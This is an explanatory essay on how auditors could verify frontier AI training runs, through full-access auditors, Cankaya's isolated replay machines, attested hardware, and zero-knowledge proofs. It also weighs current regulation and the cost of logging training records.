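An auditor with full access can both read the training data and replay the run, and checking many safety claims requires both. But the developer has to trust the auditor's staff and computer security. METR reported that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later systematically probed its public systems. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information, but an evaluator that held a leading model's weights would be a far more attractive target.

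Handing over the data may also be unlawful. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* points out that some training datasets contain personal information or copyrighted works, and that developers gathered some of these datasets under legal exceptions that don't cover sharing them. An auditor who works on the developer's premises may avoid this problem because the data stays there.

Reviewers have mostly received documents and answers to their questions, which are not enough to replay a training step. In 2025, METR reviewed a pilot risk report using Anthropic's internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* included five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

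In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every leading company give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access an employee has. The evaluators would help assess training pipelines and processes as well as finished models. He cites banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

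Embedded evaluators would be well placed to run a replay, because they could use the developer's GPUs and software. They might also have time for it. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research aimed at improving future models. If a training run took 90 days, replaying 1 percent of its steps on a tenth of the original cluster would take nine days at the original speed per GPU.

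The evaluators could also work for a government. In comments on a proposed US framework that relies on private assessors, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that government assessments could be faster while there are only about five leading developers. It also warns that a mandatory evaluation with a deadline is of little use if the agency lacks the staff to finish in time. A replay would add to the agency's workload.

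An auditor who runs the replay on the developer's machines has to trust those machines, which is a weakness if the auditor doubts the developer's honesty. A machine that already has the recorded hash stored on it could return that hash without running the replay.

### Isolated machines that release only an answer

A design by Cankaya, whose work on exact inference came up earlier, tries to remove the need for that trust. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from 2026, has a harder case in mind than a company audit: a treaty between rival states that each expect the other to cheat and to steal secrets. Nobody has built the system. It would work like this:

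1. A simple device on the cable between a group of AI servers and the outside world copies the passing traffic, hashes it and sends out only the hashes. The developer and the auditor both receive them. The developer recomputes the hashes to confirm that the device sent nothing else.
2. The developer keeps the traffic itself, or a way to regenerate it exactly, and can list what each group of hashes represents.
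3. Later, the auditor picks some hashes at random. The developer loads the matching data into isolated machines in its own building, along with the settings needed to repeat the computation exactly.
4. The isolated machines form at least three groups. The developer, the auditor and a third party each have one group that they trust. Every group checks the data against the hashes and repeats the computation.
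5. If the groups agree, a short answer leaves the building. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

Each group can split its work between two kinds of machine. A fast one, such as an ordinary AI server, repeats the computation, and a much simpler one checks the result. The simple machine sends the fast one the inputs but not the result that the developer recorded. The fast machine has to do the computation to return a matching result, so the auditor doesn't have to trust that machine's complicated chips and software.

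The only parts both sides need to inspect are simple optical ones. A splitter made of fused glass fibres sends the same light to both parties, and a one-way link lets the auditor send in a request without receiving anything back through it. These parts contain no programmable logic, so they are much easier to check than a processor.

The general approach has a precedent in arms control. Cankaya cites CIVET, which analyses radiation measurements from nuclear warheads. It uses jointly developed software on simple hardware and gives inspectors only a yes-or-no result. Devices that copy network traffic are also common. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 to capture and timestamp traffic in Frankfurt.

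Cankaya's worked example is a request to a finished model. Training is harder to monitor because the whole cluster may have to exchange gradients at every step, while a group of a few hundred chips can answer requests without exchanging much data with other groups. For training, either the monitored group would have to be as large as the cluster, or the devices would have to capture the much heavier traffic inside it, probably by sampling.

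The isolated machines would also need to be larger for training. A model the size of Marin's needs at least 67 H100s, so three groups would need about 200. Cankaya wants the groups to use different hardware and software so that they don't share a flaw, but the groups still have to produce identical answers. For training, that requires either arithmetic like CertiSum's or fast machines of the original type in every group.

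A mismatch could have an innocent cause, so Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate, with the developer disclosing more at each stage until the cause is clear. One side learns a little even from a failure, namely that the groups disagreed, so the draft also calls for a limit on how often failures may happen.

Besides replaying training, the isolated machines could run an AI model that reads the secret training data and releases only a verdict. Cankaya cites a protocol in which an AI auditor reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". This would help check claims that require someone to read the record. How far anyone could rely on such an auditor is an open question.

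Cankaya thinks political and commercial acceptance will depend on the equipment costing less than 10 percent, and ideally less than 1 percent, as much as the hardware it monitors. These figures are targets and haven't been measured. The full design is probably excessive for a company audited in its own country. A few isolated servers, random selection by the auditor and machines without access to the recorded answer would be better than a replay the developer controls.

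### Hardware that signs a statement of what it ran

Attested hardware lets an auditor check a training run without repeating it, so rounding differences between runs don't matter. A security chip records hashes of the software as the computer starts, then signs a statement linking that software to the job's inputs and outputs. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the declared code and data.

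*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes an early demonstration called AICert. It uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers, to link a fine-tuned model's weights to the code and data that produced them. Aguirre and Millet argued for this approach partly because nobody could check a training record by retraining, since repeated runs give different weights. Open-1B has since weakened that argument, although retraining a large model in full is still expensive.

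AICert was a proof of concept that covered only fine-tuning, used public data on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and had no outside audit. Aguirre and Millet say the project hadn't addressed how to detect poisoned datasets, so their claim that a verifier can attest that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors goes too far.

Both sides have to trust the chip's maker and everyone who handled the chip on its way to the data centre. That may be acceptable when a regulator and a company already rely on the same supplier. Cankaya thinks it is unrealistic between rival states, and quotes a nuclear arms control review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in electronics. Researchers in that field spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

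Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimate in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) that new hardware designed for verification would take six to ten years to go from specification to use across whole clusters. They add that the security features in NVIDIA's current GPUs can't continuously hash and sign the traffic between GPUs in one server fast enough.

### Proving a training step without showing it

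A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show another that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. For training, the developer might prove that it has weights and a batch matching published hashes, and that one training step turns those weights into new weights matching another hash. The developer generates the proof from the secret weights and data, and the auditor checks it using only the hashes.

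Proofs take far more computation than the work they describe. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took about 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a forward pass (the part of a training step that computes predictions) over 2,048 tokens for a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a step of 4.72 million tokens, as in Open-1B, would take one A100 about 21 days, excluding the gradients.

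A hundred A100s could prove about 10,800 such passes a day. This might be enough to check a sample of reinforcement learning rollouts, since an auditor can check a stored rollout with a forward pass. The match would be only approximate, because zkLLM replaces the GPU's floating-point numbers with integers and so proves a slightly different computation.

Rounding also rules out a useful shortcut. Freivalds' algorithm can check a claimed matrix product, A·B = C, without repeating the multiplication. The checker picks a random list of numbers, r, and tests whether

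A·(B·r) = C·r

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (2, 0) and (1, 3), and the claim is that A·B equals C, which has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12). If r is (1, 2), then B·r is (2, 7) and A·(B·r) is (16, 34). C·r is also (16, 34), so the claim passes. If the 12 in C were a 13, C·r would be (16, 36) and the claim would fail. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, this test takes about one five-thousandth as many multiplications as computing the product itself. But with floating-point numbers, rounding occurs at different points in the two calculations, so even a correct result can fail the test.

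Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to prove training in the GPU's own arithmetic:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, initial weights and dataset.
2. During training, the GPUs hash six intermediate results per layer at every step. Separate equipment, ideally owned by the auditor, hashes the traffic between servers, so the developer can't invent a computation that never took place.
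3. The auditor picks a step. The developer loads the stored weights and replays that step on its own GPUs.
4. A proving program takes the intermediate values from the replay as private inputs. It checks that they match the hashes, then recomputes a random sample of the arithmetic, including the rounding.
5. The developer sends the auditor a proof of about 200 kilobytes.

In this approach, the developer runs the replay, and the proof removes the need for an auditor to watch. The program would check 4,605 random entries of each matrix product, so it would almost certainly catch an error that affects at least 1 percent of the product's entries. It would usually miss an error in a single entry.

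Very little of this has run so far:

| Part of the proposal | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Deterministic training | Measured: 1.6 to 8.2 percent slower for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s |
| Hashing intermediate results | Estimated: 0.5 to 1.5 percent of training cost |
| Proving one step of a 405-billion-parameter model | Estimated: 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs, or about $14,000 |
| Proving backpropagation (the computation of gradients) for a full language model in the GPU's own arithmetic | Nobody has done it, and the first target is a model with only a million parameters |

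The slowdown in the first row grew with passage length, from 1.6 percent at 2,048 tokens to 8.2 percent at 8,192. These tests divided the work among GPUs in a relatively easy way. Many large runs instead split each matrix among the GPUs within a server. In that case, the deterministic settings that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tested reduced communication speed for large exchanges by 64 to 89 percent. They propose new software to avoid this loss.

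The estimate for proving a step seems optimistic because it assumes only 2,048 tokens, which one H100 could process in under a minute if the model fit in its memory. A real step at this scale covers millions of tokens, and each weight's gradient is a sum over all of them, so proving the full update would probably take much longer.

According to the paper, the proof of backpropagation is the highest-risk milestone, and a fundamental obstacle there would force a redesign. The paper projects a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or around mid-2029, and doesn't cover reinforcement learning or models that send each token to only a few experts. The design is plausible, but its scope is limited and its hardest part is untested, so the paper's title is too confident.

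Secrecy also limits what an auditor can learn. The proof hides the training data, so the auditor can't browse it and notice something unexpected. It works best for rules that a program can check. For a limit on computing, for example, each proof could update a running total:

total after step t = total after step t − 1 + operations in step t

The proof would fail if the total exceeded the declared limit. To check a limit on dangerous texts, a public classifier could run inside the proof on a sample of the data. Neither check would cover an undeclared second run, and replay would not either.

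### What each side has to trust

| Arrangement | The developer relies on | The auditor relies on | State of development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auditor with full access | The auditor's staff and security | The developer's machines, if the replay runs there | Anthropic has begun giving embedded evaluators access |
| Isolated machines | The isolation, and its own group of machines | Its own group of machines, and guards on the building | A design |
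| Attested hardware | The chip's maker and supply chain | The same | A 2024 demonstration for fine-tuning |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The cryptography | The cryptography, the checking program, and an independent record of network traffic | Working for some inference, but not for frontier pretraining |

Giving an auditor full access is the only arrangement that could work on a large training run now, and it lets the auditor follow up on surprises. But outsiders have to trust the auditor. Isolated machines seem the best next step, because they need exact replay and ordinary hardware rather than new chips or cryptography.

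### What present rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations of training compute for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that the threshold relies on developers' own reports, because regulators have no technical way to verify a training run. Aguirre and Millet say the Act requires clear documentation of training, including the amount of compute. But a developer can report the compute used without keeping the data order, seeds and checkpoints needed to replay the run.

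California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to leading developers. Anthropic says its June proposal goes further than the law in those two states by requiring developers to publish regular risk reports and regularly engage independent evaluators. By this account, neither state requires developers to give independent evaluators access, for a replay or any other purpose. Apollo Research also describes evaluators' current access as voluntary.

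Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed federal legislation to require embedded evaluators. According to Stanton, every leading company would have to give them "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls. Government agencies or licensed third parties would also test each model, and the government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.

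US legislation has largely stalled. The Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, want to regulate AI, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

Even compulsory access wouldn't allow a replay if the company hadn't kept the right record. A rule meant to make replay possible would have to specify each part of that record and how long to keep it, and require deterministic training.

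### The cost, and the case for logging first

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their system would add $2 million to $10 million to the cost of a $100 million training run. Most of that would come from deterministic training, which is slower and would add $1.6 million to $8.2 million. Hashing would add $0.5 million to $1.5 million, and a mixture of small and large proofs would add about $326,000. The added cost would be lower for developers that already train deterministically, as Google and DeepSeek have done.

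Storage could be a larger expense. The same estimate puts the cost of keeping 81 terabytes at about $50,000 a year. At that rate, the more than 4 petabytes of checkpoints from a run like Marin's would cost about $2.7 million a year. Keeping one checkpoint in ten would cost about $270,000 a year, but an auditor would then have to replay stretches ten times as long. Every checkpoint is also another copy of the weights to protect from theft. Keeping the full training data for years may conflict with people's right to have their personal data erased.

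Six 32-byte hashes per layer for a model with 126 layers take up only about 24 kilobytes per step, or 2.4 gigabytes for 100,000 steps. A developer could commit to each step's list of hashes by publishing a single hash of that list.

Logging is a good place to start because Cankaya's design separates recording evidence from examining it, so auditors can return to old records with better software. Embedded evaluators could use a record for a replay this year, and the same record could support a zero-knowledge proof later if such proofs become practical. If a model causes an incident, investigators could open only the relevant part of the record. Logs can also answer some questions without any replay, as with the grading mistakes at OpenAI and Anthropic.

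Developers can reasonably object that they would be paying to preserve evidence against themselves while competitors kept nothing. A legal duty on all developers would remove much of that disadvantage. But hashes have to be published while a run is in progress, so developers who wait for such a law can't publish them for runs that finish before it passes.
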